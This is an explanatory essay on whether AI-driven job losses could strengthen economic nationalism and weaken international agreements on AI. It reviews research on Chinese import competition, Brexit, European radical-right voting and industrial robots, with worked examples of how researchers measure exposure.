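# AI job loss, economic nationalism and international cooperation on AI

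## What is the worry, and which steps does it depend on?

Economic nationalism is the view that economic policy should favour a nation's own firms and workers over foreign ones, even if that makes the economy less open. Parties that hold some version of this view have grown in western Europe since the 1990s, and economists and political scientists trace part of that growth to regions that lost work to imports. Artificial intelligence (AI) may cause similar job losses. If voters respond as they did in those regions, governments could find it harder to agree with one another, including about AI.

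The possibility is a problem because some risks of AI cross borders. Testing its own systems carefully gives a state little protection from a dangerous system trained carelessly elsewhere. AI could therefore produce domestic politics that keep states from managing it together.

### Five steps

Spelled out, the worry is a chain:

1. AI displaces workers. AI displacement means the loss of jobs, hours or hiring because AI does work that people were paid to do.
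2. Those workers, or people around them, feel aggrieved.
3. They blame foreigners (trading partners, immigrants, contractors overseas), or politicians persuade them to.
4. Nationalist parties win votes, or other parties adopt nationalist policies to keep theirs.
5. Governments then refuse, weaken or leave agreements on AI.

The argument fails if any step fails, and each could. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, points out that AI could hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually, create new ones, or do all of these at once. Only hollowing out jobs would strongly support the argument's first step. Displaced workers who soon find equal work may not be resentful, and the same may be true of workers whom the state compensates well, though researchers disagree about how much compensation helps. Angry workers may also direct their anger at other targets, such as technology barons, whom Newsday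 describes as objects of popular anger partly because they are wealthy and partly because they warn of dire consequences but carry on regardless. Nationalist parties can campaign on job losses and still lose elections. A nationalist government may also sign an AI agreement because it thinks the agreement serves the nation.

A chain of steps like this is less likely to play out than it sounds. If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have about a 17% chance. Even at 90% a step, it would be only 59%. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has good estimates for the steps, but they show that a person can find every step plausible and still be wrong to expect the outcome.

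Fear of job loss can start the chain even while displacement is low, because people can act politically on a layoff they only expect. According to Newsday, 40% of Americans in one poll feared losing their job to technology, up from 28% two years before.

### The rival chain

The same job losses could instead support international cooperation. Aggrieved workers might blame AI itself, or the companies that sell it, and demand limits. Their government may worry that acting alone would give an advantage to countries without such limits, and so have a reason to seek joint limits.

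*Automation and its Discontents* (2025), a philosophy paper about preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI, recommends using this mechanism on purpose. It argues that there are serious ethical and practical problems with a proposal by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne to treat AI accidents as warning shots that would rally support for a ban. It proposes using unrest over automation instead, because widespread job loss could mobilise labour movements around the world, and their pressure could produce an enforceable international ban on frontier AI research.

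The two chains share their first two steps and diverge at the third. Evidence about whom voters blame is therefore more useful for telling them apart than evidence about how many jobs disappear.

The rival chain also has a weak step, because voters who want limits on AI may not want limits agreed with other countries. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, expects AI to be the most important issue in the 2028 American presidential election and expects public pressure to end the present lack of regulation. Yet McGuire recommends combining safety rules at home and a broad sharing of the gains with the largest possible American lead over China. Senator Bernie Sanders drew the opposite conclusion about China, urging President Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence (Sanders 2026). His appeal took the nuclear agreements of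 the 1980s as its model. Although Sanders is a politician of the labour left, the appeal does not illustrate the rival chain, because it rested on the danger of AI acting outside human control rather than on jobs.

### What the terms cover

Protectionism, the narrowest of the political terms, means policies that shield domestic producers or workers from foreign competition, such as tariffs, quotas and outsourcing taxes. One example is the 25% tariff that the United States put on imported steel in 2018. Economic nationalism is the wider outlook from which such policies often come. In *Economic Nationalism and the Populist Radical Right* (2026), a study of Germany's Alternative für Deutschland and France's Rassemblement National, economic nationalism includes a preference for the nation's industries and workers, a wish to strengthen or restore the national currency, and hostility to the neo-liberal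 order.

Other researchers define the group differently, which changes the count. According to the American Economic Association's *The factions of populism* (2019), the political economists Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig reserve the label "economic nationalist" for parties that combine tough limits on trade and immigration with conservative economic proposals at home. This excludes a separate "isolationist left", which includes Greece's Syriza and Italy's Five Star Movement. Together the two groups rose from under 40% of the western European vote in 1985 to nearly 60% in 2015. The broader count may matter more for AI agreements, since left-wing governments can also distrust international deals.

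Populism is politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite, and it exists on the left and the right. In *Populism and the Economics of Globalization*, the economist Dani Rodrik observes that left-wing populism has predominated in Latin America and right-wing populism in Europe, and he relates the difference to which social divisions politicians choose to highlight. Syriza is a left-wing example. The Rassemblement National belongs to the radical right, whose parties combine nationalism, opposition to immigration and hostility to established elites. A populist may campaign against bankers but not foreigners, so a populist victory does not by itself complete the fourth step.

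AI cooperation means agreements or routine joint work between states on compute, evaluation standards or safety. It excludes ordinary trade in AI products. Compute is the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. In 2023, for example, the Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in restricting exports of advanced chipmaking machines, largely to keep them from China. Evaluation standards are agreed methods for testing what models can do and how safe they are. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested a new Anthropic model before its release. Cooperation on safety means that states promise to limit dangerous uses or development. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

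The chipmaking example shows that states can cooperate against another state. Governments can also act alone. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes how the American government invoked export controls in 2026 to keep foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's most powerful model. Export controls exist to protect national security, so a state can turn away from cooperation for reasons unrelated to job loss. Anyone who blames a failed agreement on job loss first has to rule out national security as the explanation.

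### Who has to lose what?

Much of the evidence measures exposure, meaning how open a worker, occupation or region is to a shock, which does not by itself imply a loss. The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2024 that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI. Jeremy Shapiro of the European Council on Foreign Relations, who cites this figure in *The Next Great Transformation*, published in The Ideas Letter, adds that roughly half of those jobs could be harmed through layoffs, the erosion of tasks or lower wages, while AI may make the others more productive.

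Job loss can be hard to see. Shapiro describes law firms and consultancies that use AI for work junior staff used to do, so entry-level jobs disappear even where total employment holds steady. A graduate whom no firm hires as a result counts as displaced here, but is never dismissed and may never learn the cause.

Researchers usually estimate a region's exposure to an economic shock from its past mix of industries. *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (Colantone and Stanig, 2018) measured exposure to Chinese imports this way in its study of elections in 15 western European countries between 1988 and 2007. When Chinese textile exports surge, a region where a third of the workforce once made textiles scores high on such a measure, while a region of civil servants scores low. The score estimates how hard the shock should hit a region, but doesn't record which residents lost their jobs.

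Job loss can also change the votes of people who kept their jobs. Colantone and Stanig report in *Globalisation and economic nationalism* that the radical right did best in the regions most exposed to Chinese exports, and that within those regions people voted alike whether or not they worked in the affected industries. People whose own jobs are safe, such as teachers in a mill town, still see the local shops close. A study of regions can therefore find a political effect where a study of laid-off individuals finds little, and both can be right. Shapiro notes that exposure to AI extends to professional, clerical and service work. If those workers live scattered among people whose jobs are safe, the regional effect seen with imports may be weaker. If they cluster in particular cities, it may return in places that the earlier shocks spared.

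### Where the idea comes from

The idea that economic dislocation leads people to demand protection is much older than AI. The economic historian Karl Polanyi gave it its classic form in *The Great Transformation* (1944), which described the nineteenth century as a "double movement" in which markets expanded and a countermovement arose to check them. Polanyi argued that a pure market system has to treat labour and land as commodities, or goods produced for sale, although neither is produced for sale. When the price of an ordinary good collapses, its makers can produce less of it, but a worker whose labour nobody wants still has to eat.

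Through the countermovement, workers got factory legislation and social laws, farmers got tariffs, and businesses got central banks to shield them from swings in the price level. Polanyi's theory thus predicts a demand for protection, but not whether people will seek it through domestic policies such as unemployment insurance or through barriers at the border such as tariffs. Polanyi thought fascism grew out of deadlock in the struggle between classes.

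Shapiro, applying Polanyi to AI, suggests why voters might now prefer border measures. Firms can move profits and assets abroad, which makes national taxes and labour rules look weak, but a state can still enforce tariffs and migration controls. Shapiro also doubts that governments will coordinate deeply on taxes and social standards, because each fears losing investment or its technological edge. If that is right, weak cooperation makes border measures attractive, and border measures then weaken cooperation further.

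The political scientist John Ruggie turned Polanyi's history into a theory of international agreements. In *International regimes, transactions, and change*, Ruggie (1982) argued that efforts to rebuild an open world economy between the world wars would have failed even under a strong leader. Governments had by then accepted responsibility for jobs and prices at home, and the international gold-based currency system that the League of Nations promoted would have put the exchange rate ahead of both. This challenged the common view that an open world economy needs a dominant power to uphold it, and that the interwar efforts failed because Britain had grown too weak.

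The settlement after 1945 resolved the conflict through what Ruggie called embedded liberalism, in which states opened their markets under common rules but stayed free to protect their people at home. Ruggie wrote that "its multilateralism would be predicated upon domestic interventionism". Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, members had to extend trade concessions to one another without discrimination, but a member could take emergency action if a past tariff cut threatened to injure a domestic producer. It could also restrict imports to correct payments difficulties, even when its own full-employment policies had caused them. The United States never ratified the charter of a more ambitious International Trade Organization, so commodity markets, restrictive business practices and international investment stayed outside the rules. This is a small example of the last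 step of the chain, in which domestic politics limits what states can agree on.

*The Principles of Embedded Liberalism*, a later essay by Ruggie and a co-author, states the lesson: "markets that societies do not recognize as legitimate cannot last." But it is uncertain whether this applies to AI policy. Ruggie was explaining rules on money and trade, which directly affect wages and prices. An agreement on how to test AI models puts nobody out of work, and most voters will never hear of it. A nationalist government could raise tariffs while leaving the testing agreement in place.

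In *It's Déjà Vu All Over Again* (September 2026), Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations and a former United States Trade Representative, explicitly compares AI to globalization and argues that they are alike in four ways. Both bring fears of major job loss. Both spread their gains unequally. Globalization lowered prices for everybody, but few shoppers gave it credit, and AI is enriching a handful of people and companies long before the wider public sees much benefit. Both reduce people's sense of control, globalization by moving decisions to faraway strangers and AI by handing them to systems that nobody fully understands. Both also seem inevitable.

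Froman's essay offers an experienced negotiator's judgement, without data on votes, and concedes that some of the feared displacement has not happened yet. Its parallels are most persuasive on the second step, why people would resent AI, and less helpful on the third. When a factory moved to another country, workers had an obvious foreign target for blame. An American clerk who loses work to an American company's software does not, so someone would have to direct the blame abroad. This is plausible, since *Misattributed blame* (2021), an analysis of an American election survey, found that workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to favour immigration restrictions.

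### Why the links need separate tests

Little research tests the whole chain, and even the older, better-studied question of how globalization feeds populism has not been tested in full. *Why Does Globalization Fuel Populism?* (Rodrik 2020) describes four routes from an economic shock to a populist vote. Voters may directly want protection or redistribution. Insecurity may sharpen their sense of who belongs and who does not. Parties may adopt more populist programmes. Parties, typically on the right, may also inflame questions of culture and identity to draw attention away from the economy. Rodrik found no empirical study that covered all four routes, and virtually no systematic work on the last.

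Rodrik also warns against confusing why so many people vote for populists with why that number rose. Culture changes slowly, so it may explain much of the populist vote but little of its rise. The worry about AI concerns a rise in nationalist voting, so a finding that long-held cultural attitudes predict nationalist votes would not refute it.

All four routes begin with trade, finance or immigration and end with how people vote, one step short of any AI agreement. There is less evidence on AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, treats it as an open question whether parties will take up what voters want done about AI and work. Most of what researchers know about the middle of the chain therefore comes from earlier shocks, and it applies imperfectly to AI. A link that held for textile workers in the 1990s may not hold for paralegals now. Combining the strongest result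 for each step, from different countries and decades, would also make the chain look better supported than it has been in any one place.

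## Did import competition turn voters toward nationalist parties?

The earlier shock that researchers have studied most closely is the China shock, the rapid growth of Chinese manufacturing exports from the 1990s and its effects on workers in importing countries. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) puts China's share of the world's manufacturing exports at 4.8% in 2000 and 15.1% in 2010. Most studies find that places that competed directly with these goods moved further towards nationalist or right-wing politicians than other places did, usually by a few percentage points of the vote. A gap of that size can decide a close election, but it leaves much of the nationalist vote unexplained.

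### How researchers measure exposure

Comparing towns that lost factories with towns that kept them would mislead, because factories close for many reasons, including new machines, poor management and falling demand. Researchers want to isolate the part that came from China. The shift-share design does this by combining a region's earlier mix of industries (the shares) with the later growth of imports in each industry (the shifts):

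exposure = sum over all industries of (share of the region's workers in the industry) × (growth in imports per worker in that industry nationwide)

In a hypothetical country with 200,000 textile workers and 500,000 machinery workers, imports of Chinese textiles grow by €1 billion over five years and imports of Chinese machinery by €500 million. The increase is €5,000 per textile worker and €1,000 per machinery worker.

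The country has two regions of interest, Millbrook and Portside, and 40% of the workers in each have factory jobs. In Millbrook, 30% of workers make textiles and 10% make machinery. In Portside, 10% make textiles and 30% make machinery. Everybody else works in services, which don't compete with Chinese imports.

- Millbrook's exposure is 0.30 × €5,000 + 0.10 × €1,000 = €1,600 per worker.
- Portside's exposure is 0.10 × €5,000 + 0.30 × €1,000 = €800 per worker.

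The two regions have the same number of factory workers, so their exposure differs only because of what they made. If the nationalist vote rises by 10 points in Millbrook and 8 in Portside, the extra €800 of exposure is associated with 2 extra points. Real studies make this comparison across hundreds of regions and adjust for other differences between them. The comparison cannot detect the effect of anything that changed the vote equally in both regions, such as a corruption scandal or a national campaign against free trade.

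Imports can also grow for reasons unrelated to China. Colantone and Stanig worried about two. In a boom, consumers buy more of everything, so imports rise while home factories also do well and contented voters stay with the government. That would make the political effect of imports look too small. Governments might also shield industries in the districts that matter most to them, where voters already favour mainstream parties. Low exposure would then coincide with a low radical-right vote that trade did not cause, making the effect of imports look too large.

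To address this, they used Chinese exports to the United States in place of Chinese exports to each European country. A boom in Italy does not make Americans buy more Chinese shoes, so if imports of Chinese shoes surge in both places, the cause is probably in China. A researcher would recalculate the scores for Millbrook and Portside from American imports, use the new scores to predict the actual ones, and relate only the predicted part to votes. Economists call the substitute measure an instrument. To study the United States, Autor and colleagues used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Australia, Germany and Japan.

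An instrument does not remove every bias. If Americans and Italians start buying more shoes at the same time, the boom can bias the estimate again. Textile towns may also differ from machinery towns in ways that affect votes, such as having older or less educated residents, and they may have been drifting to the right anyway. Adjusting for such differences can change the estimate a great deal. In one of Autor and colleagues' estimates, each extra percentage point of Chinese import penetration (imports as a share of the home market) raised the Republican presidential vote by 5.6 points when they adjusted only for local industries and occupations, but by 1.6 points when they also adjusted for region, demographics and earlier elections.

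The margins of error can also be too small. Two textile towns at opposite ends of a country get nearly the same exposure score and suffer the same shocks, so a study of 400 regions may contain much less independent information than 400 unrelated regions would provide.

### American elections

Autor and colleagues studied 432 districts of the House of Representatives and compared a district at the 75th percentile of exposure to import competition with one at the 25th. Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican rose by 11.8 percentage points more in the more exposed district. The estimated effect on the Republican share of the vote was slightly negative. Republicans seem to have gained votes in close districts, where a few points can decide a seat, and lost them in safe ones, although the estimates for each group are imprecise.

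The effect on seats first appeared in the 2010 midterm elections, when many candidates of the Tea Party, a right-wing movement within the Republican Party, entered Congress. It lasted through 2016. Republican gains went to the more conservative half of the party. In districts where most residents were non-white or Hispanic, imports instead helped liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both kinds of district. Liberal and conservative donors also gave more in exposed districts, but moderate donors did not. Import competition therefore polarised politics, and Republicans gained seats overall because many more districts have a white majority.

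Presidential elections are easier to interpret because every county chooses between the same candidates. A county in the upper part of the exposure ranking moved towards the Republican by about one percentage point more than a county in the lower part, both from 2000 to 2008 and from 2000 to 2016. Both estimates are only marginally significant. The difference is small, but the 2016 election was close. Autor and colleagues calculate that if import competition had grown half as much, Hillary Clinton would have carried Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan and won. They warn that this assumes imports affected the election only through votes in the exposed places. They call their overall evidence "strong though not definitive".

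These studies measured votes, winners, donations and television audiences (viewers in exposed regions turned towards Fox News), but not what voters thought about trade. A Republican vote was also not a nationalist vote for most of this period, since the party had supported free trade since the 1950s. Votes in Congress on trade are a better sign of nationalism. James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall found that import competition made members more likely to support protectionist bills. The effect was as large in safe Democratic districts as in safe Republican ones, and about twice as large in competitive districts. Nationalist policy can therefore spread without a nationalist party winning, if politicians in other parties fear losing their seats.

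Voters harmed by trade clearly react, but which party benefits seems to depend on the period and on what the parties offer. Che and colleagues found that Democrats gained votes in congressional elections in the American counties most exposed to import competition from China during the 2000s. Choi and colleagues, whose work Rodrik reviews, studied the North American Free Trade Agreement of 1993, which opened the American market to Mexico. They found that the counties most exposed to Mexican goods had tended to vote Democratic but had turned heavily Republican by 2000.

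### Brexit

The 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union (EU) allows a simpler comparison, because every region answered the same question on the same day. In *Global Competition and Brexit*, Colantone and Stanig (2016) measured the exposure of 167 regions to Chinese imports, based on each region's industries in 1989 and the growth of those imports from 1990 to 2007. The average five-year increase in imports ranged from €60 per worker in central London to €750 in Leicester. Within the same part of the country, support for Leave was on average about 2 percentage points higher in regions with one standard deviation (€140) more exposure. Leave won with 51.9%, so a 2-point difference was politically important.

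The Gwent Valleys in Wales had much higher exposure to import competition than Cardiff and the Vale of Glamorgan. The model predicts a gap of 4.5 points between the two regions, but the actual gap was 16 points. Import competition may explain part of the actual gap, but other factors explain more of it.

They also used a survey of how more than 31,000 people meant to vote, taken in the weeks before the referendum. People in exposed regions were more likely to favour Leave, including service workers whose jobs Chinese factories could not take. Retired people were the exception. Hostility to immigration strongly predicted a Leave vote, and once the researchers accounted for it, exposure to imports added very little to the prediction. But that hostility was higher in regions more exposed to imports, and it had no clear relation to how many immigrants lived there.

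Colantone and Stanig suggest that immigration may have served as a scapegoat for losses caused by trade. The data fit that explanation, but they would also fit if manufacturing towns had been more hostile to immigration before any Chinese goods arrived. A survey taken once cannot show which came first. *Global Competition and Brexit* (Colantone and Stanig 2018), the published version of the study, also found that support for Leave was higher where more people had come from countries that had recently joined the EU, so immigration had some effect of its own.

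A Leave vote is also an ambiguous measure of nationalism, because some voters wanted national sovereignty or less immigration, while others wanted to punish the prime minister, who had campaigned for Remain.

### Nationalist parties in Europe

To study parties, Colantone and Stanig combined votes with platforms. They covered 76 general elections in 198 western European regions. For each party they took counts of nationalist statements in its manifesto, and of statements in the opposite direction, and calculated

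nationalism score = log(0.5 + nationalist statements) − log(0.5 + opposite statements)

A manifesto with 20 nationalist statements and 5 opposite ones scores about 1.3, and one with equal numbers of each scores zero. Each district's score is the average of the parties' scores, weighted by their vote shares there. In districts more exposed to import competition, the average became more nationalist, the electorate as a whole moved to the right, and the radical right won more votes.

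The score has two weaknesses. It counts praise for the national way of life, traditional morality, and law and order, so a party can score highly without supporting tariffs. A district's average can also rise without anyone there changing their vote, if a party that always wins 15% writes a more nationalist manifesto. The researchers therefore also reported the radical right's share of the vote, which avoids both problems. The study is stronger because the EU sets tariffs for all its members, which left national governments little room to protect favoured regions from imports.

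The same method gives similar results within single countries. Rodrik's review includes studies by Christian Dippel and colleagues on German counties and by Clément Malgouyres on French cantons. Both found that far-right parties gained more votes where competition from low-wage countries was greater. Rodrik finds these results surprising, since European workers have stronger safety nets than American workers and Chinese imports rarely featured in European campaigns.

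Left-wing parties did not benefit either, although they promise to compensate people who lose from trade. Colantone, Ottaviano and Stanig (2024), in *A Popular Backlash Against Globalization?*, report that exposure to trade had no significant effect on support for the protectionist left and, if anything, reduced support for the pro-trade left. Colantone and Stanig argue that voters had stopped believing in compensation, partly because mobile capital is hard to tax and partly because a politician who promises help in return for open markets may later break the promise. A tariff then looks more reliable than compensation, even when it comes with cuts to the welfare state. Voters' choices also depend on which parties are running. In Italian areas hurt by trade, the Five Star Movement won over voters who had previously supported the radical right.

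### Did voters' opinions change?

Votes for protectionist parties can rise without any rise in protectionist opinion. Colantone and colleagues scored party platforms in 23 democracies between 1980 and 2019 on trade, sovereignty and international organisations. From the mid-1990s, votes shifted towards parties more hostile to all three, and the make-up of parliaments and governments shifted too. Public opinion surveys show no clear overall shift in the same direction. The researchers conclude that opinions have become more divided, and that parties at the protectionist end have become better at winning votes. They add that voters who are angry about how things are going can help such a party without blaming trade.

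Opinion may still have changed in some places. The Niskanen Center's *Did Chinese Trade Competition Increase Nativism and Elect Trump?* presents James Bisbee's finding that Americans living near businesses hit by Chinese competition became more negative about trade, immigration and American leadership in the world. Such local changes can disappear in a national average if opinion elsewhere moves the other way.

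Australia and New Zealand are exceptions to the international pattern, as both moved away from protectionism over the same decades. Colantone and colleagues suggest this is because both countries export commodities and profited from China's growth. Two countries are limited evidence, but they fit the view that economic losses drove the shift toward protectionism elsewhere.

### How much does economic loss explain?

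The blog essay *Does economic hardship really explain populism?* discusses the only meta-analysis of causal studies on this question. The meta-analysis statistically combined 144 estimates from 36 studies of how economic insecurity affects populism, on the left and the right. The sources of insecurity included imports, robots, austerity and unemployment. All 36 studies found some effect, and a recurring estimate was that insecurity explained about a third of recent surges in populism.

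The invented regions show how such a share can be calculated. Each €800 of exposure went with 2 points of the vote, so the two regions' average exposure of €1,200 would correspond to 3 points. The nationalist vote rose by an average of 9 points, so imports appear to explain a third of the rise. This calculation assumes that the relation between the regions holds down to zero exposure, and that imports had no nationwide effect on votes, which the comparison could not detect. Such an effect could make the true share higher or lower.

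The published estimates are probably too high on average. Researchers and journals tend to favour striking results, and the meta-analysis found significant signs of this publication bias. Less precise studies reported larger effects, as one would expect if small studies with weak results went unpublished. After correction, the average partial correlation between insecurity and populism fell from 0.058 to 0.016, a drop of more than 70%, but remained above zero. These figures measure how clearly the studies detected a link, not how many votes it moved. No reliable corrected share exists, and the essay rightly warns against concluding that a third becomes a tenth.

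The essay also criticises how people interpret the estimates. Of the 47 estimates for exposure to imports, 28 were positive and 19 showed no effect or a negative one. The results for job insecurity were similarly mixed, with 24 positive estimates and 18 others. Austerity and subjective hardship, meaning how badly off people feel, had much more consistent effects. The essay argues that subjective hardship is a poor guide to actual hardship, because partisanship and gloomy news influence how people see the economy. It therefore questions the popular account that factory closures produced populism.

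The 19 estimates without a clear positive result are a good objection to the claim that import competition always helps populists. Guiso and colleagues, for example, found that imports raised populist voting inside the eurozone and lowered it outside. The 19 estimates are a weaker objection to the claim that imports have any effect, because a study with few regions can miss a real one. If imports had no effect, chance alone would produce about one significant positive result among the 47 estimates. Selective publication has surely inflated the number, but probably not from one to 28.

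The essay also infers that if economic factors explain a third of the surge, other factors must explain the remaining two-thirds. This does not follow, because causes can work together. Suppose nationalists gain 12 points in places that both lost factories and distrust immigrants, and nothing in places with one or neither of these features. Preventing the factory closures would have prevented the whole gain, and so would removing the distrust, so each cause explains 100% of the gain and the shares add up to 200%.

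### Economic loss or threatened status?

The best-known alternative to the economic explanation is status threat, the fear among members of a dominant group that the group is losing its standing. The political scientist Diana Mutz argued in 2018 that status threat, not economic hardship, explained Donald Trump's 2016 victory. In surveys of the same Americans in 2012 and 2016, Mutz found that people whose finances had worsened were no more likely than others to shift toward Trump. Support for Trump instead correlated with worry about the position of white, Christian and male Americans at home and of the United States abroad.

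The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalysed Mutz's data that year and rejected the conclusion. He argued that the data could not separate status threat from economic interests, and that the repeated surveys were consistent with economic interests mattering at least as much. Much of the dispute is over how to interpret opposition to trade and fear of China. Mutz treated both as signs of threatened status, but a machinist who opposes Chinese imports may simply be defending a job.

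Mutz's finding about personal finances is consistent with the regional studies, which found that people respond to what happens around them even when their own jobs are safe. But it is evidence against the simpler explanation that nationalist voters are mostly people who have become poorer.

Rodrik's own analysis of a 2016 American election survey offers some support to each side. Among Trump voters as a whole, worry about money did not predict the vote, while hostility to racial equality predicted it strongly. But the 154 respondents who switched from Barack Obama in 2012 to Trump worried more about money than other Obama voters did, and were more hostile to trade agreements, immigration and racial equality. These are correlations in a small group, and Rodrik does not claim they are causal, but people who switched are the ones who can account for a change in the vote.

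Colantone and colleagues borrow the medical term "comorbidity" to describe how job losses and a sense of group threat can occur together and make each other worse. Job losses can make people more hostile to outsiders, and people who already feel that their group is under threat may take job losses more seriously.

### Which of Rodrik's channels has support?

Rodrik's four channels help specify how the two might combine. The American members of Congress who turned towards protectionist bills seem to have expected the direct channel, in which voters demand protection. The politics of Polish mortgages is an even clearer example of this channel. Many Poles had borrowed in Swiss francs, and the franc rose sharply in 2015. Ahlquist and colleagues found that, among people who had previously supported the government, these borrowers were more likely than others to defect to Law and Justice, a right-wing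 populist party that promised to shift the cost to the banks.

On the role of identity, Cerrato and colleagues found that Chinese imports made Americans more hostile to immigrants and minorities but did not change their views on trade. This conflicts with Bisbee's finding that views on trade also worsened. The hostility Cerrato and colleagues found extended to Muslims, who make up too little of the American workforce for job competition to be a likely reason. In Britain, Steiner and Harms found that Chinese imports made people more nationalist but did not increase their support for redistribution.

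Parties also changed what they offered voters, as Law and Justice did in Poland when it courted mortgage holders. Cerrato and colleagues found that Republican presidential candidates' speeches became more hostile to trade and immigration between 2008 and 2016. Rodrik found that the remaining explanation, that parties use identity to distract voters, was almost untested.

Some political backlashes happen without economic loss. Marco Tabellini studied American cities between 1910 and 1930, when immigration was very high. Cities that received more immigrants elected more conservative representatives, even though employment there rose, including in the occupations where immigrants competed most. The hostility was mainly toward Catholic and Jewish immigrants, who would have had the same effect on jobs as Protestant immigrants. A nationalist vote in a town that has lost jobs is therefore not enough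 to show that the job losses caused it.

### The skills of the people who lose

What a country imports and who moves there may matter more than how open it is. IZA World of Labor's *Populism and the skill-content of globalization*, by Frédéric Docquier and colleagues, summarises research on about 660 elections in 55 countries over 60 years. The researchers scored manifestos for attacks on elites and promises to protect the people. They tracked the vote for populist parties and how much populist language all parties used.

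When a country imported more goods made by low-skilled workers, right-wing populists won more votes, and populist language spread to other parties. Low-skilled immigration left the total populist vote unchanged but moved some of it from left-wing to right-wing populists. High-skilled immigration and imports of technology-intensive goods were associated with less support for right-wing populism. Economic crises, the decline of manufacturing and the spread of the internet strengthened the effects of globalization, while a wider range of trading partners and of immigrants' home countries weakened them.

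These findings do not rule out that a shock to educated workers, as AI may turn out to be, would help the radical right. Docquier and colleagues suggest that high-skill trade and immigration may reassure voters or bring economic benefits, so their result may describe countries in which educated workers were doing well. Large numbers of accountants and lawyers losing work would be a different situation, and the China shock offers little evidence about it because it fell hardest on less educated factory workers.

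## Did robots and computers have the same effect on voting?

Machines are a closer parallel to AI than imports are, because they replace workers without moving the work to another country. Industrial robots seem to have helped the radical right in western Europe, as Chinese imports did, and may have helped Donald Trump in 2016. Office computers had a weaker and more mixed effect, partly because many people who used them at work benefited.

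### The job a person would have had

The main evidence comes from *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), which covers 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. It compares individual voters as well as regions, because a robot can harm one worker in a town and help another, and an average for the town would hide both effects.

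Asking people what job they do and scoring how easily a machine could do it misses those whom automation has already harmed. If a robot replaces a welder who then finds temporary work as a cleaner, the welder would look safe from automation because cleaning is hard to automate. If the welder found no work at all, there would be no job to score. A school-leaver who would once have joined the car plant but now serves fast food would also look safe.

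Anelli and colleagues instead estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before robots spread:

exposure = growth in the country's stock of robots × sum over all occupations of (chance of working in the occupation × how easily machines could do it)

The chances come from labour force surveys of the early 1990s, which show how often people of a given age, sex, education and region worked in each occupation. The scores for how easily machines could do each job are Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimates of each occupation's probability of computerisation.

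In a hypothetical country with three occupations, the scores are 0.9 for assemblers, 0.6 for shop workers and 0.1 for teachers. Two groups from the same region might compare like this:

- In the early 1990s, 60% of men who had left school at 16 were assemblers, 30% were shop workers and 10% were teachers. Their average score is 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.73.
- Of women with degrees, 5% were assemblers, 15% were shop workers and 80% were teachers. Their average score is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.215.

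If the country's stock of robots then grows by 10% before an election, the exposure score is 0.073 for the men and 0.0215 for the women. A man with this background gets the same score whatever his current job, and even if he is unemployed.

Firms buy more robots in booms, which could hide any effect of robots on votes, just as booms could hide an effect of imports. The researchers therefore used robot growth in other countries as an instrument.

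### What the 2.8 points mean

The World's *The Italian job* (2022) reports the study's main result as a rise of 2.8 percentage points in the probability of voting for the radical right, against a baseline of 4.8%, but doesn't mention how much extra exposure produces that rise. In a 2019 working-paper version, *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig), the figure is for an increase in exposure of one standard deviation, or 0.051. Multiplying this by the estimated effect of a full unit of exposure, 0.552, gives about 0.028, or 2.8 points.

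The two hypothetical groups differ by 0.0515, almost exactly one standard deviation. If 48 in every 1,000 women with degrees voted for the radical right, the model would predict about 76 in every 1,000 of the men. That is a large relative increase, but more than 900 in every 1,000 men would still vote for somebody else.

In its summary of the published result, Bocconi University, where the three researchers work, says voters at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 points more likely to support the radical right than voters at the 25th. This fits the other figure, since those percentiles usually lie a little more than one standard deviation apart.

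Both numbers describe gaps between voters, not a rise of about 3 points in the radical right's total vote caused by robots. The gaps between people in the same region are smaller than these numbers suggest. In Lombardy in 2006, where the spread of exposure was typical, the most and least exposed people differed by a little over 3 points. In northern France in 2002, where the spread was unusually wide, the gap reached 6.5 points. The entire range of people in an ordinary region produces about the same gap as the middle half of the whole sample, so much of the variation in exposure must lie between countries and years with fast robot growth and those with slow growth.

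The size of the effect also depends on which scores are used. When the researchers replaced Frey and Osborne's scores with workers' opinions from a 1997 survey about whether new technology destroys jobs, one standard deviation of exposure added 1.3 points instead of 2.8.

A more serious doubt is that the exposure measure partly reflects education and sex, and less educated men may prefer the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. Anelli and colleagues tried to separate these effects by adjusting for voters' current occupational class, basic values and attitude to gay rights. The estimate fell by about a quarter, which implies 2.1 points. The adjustment may remove some of the effect of automation, because losing out to machines can itself change people's values. In Dolan's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* (2022), Stanig says that more exposed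 people also felt their social status was under threat and were more hostile to immigrants.

Comparing regions is a partial check, because a region's score depends on its old industries and not on any voter's education. In the 2019 version, one standard deviation more robot exposure raised the radical right's vote share by 1.8 points, compared with an average share of 5.7%. The regional effect was 1.4 points when estimated from individual votes and adjusted for age, sex and education. Together, the estimates support an effect of roughly one to three points per standard deviation of exposure.

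### Which parties gained, and was it really imports?

By the same measure, exposure added about 2.3 points to the vote for right-wing parties that favoured protectionism, and reduced the votes for the pro-trade left and the pro-trade right by about 1.4 points each. The protectionist left made no statistically significant gain. But The World reports that in the published study the radical left gained a third as much as the radical right.

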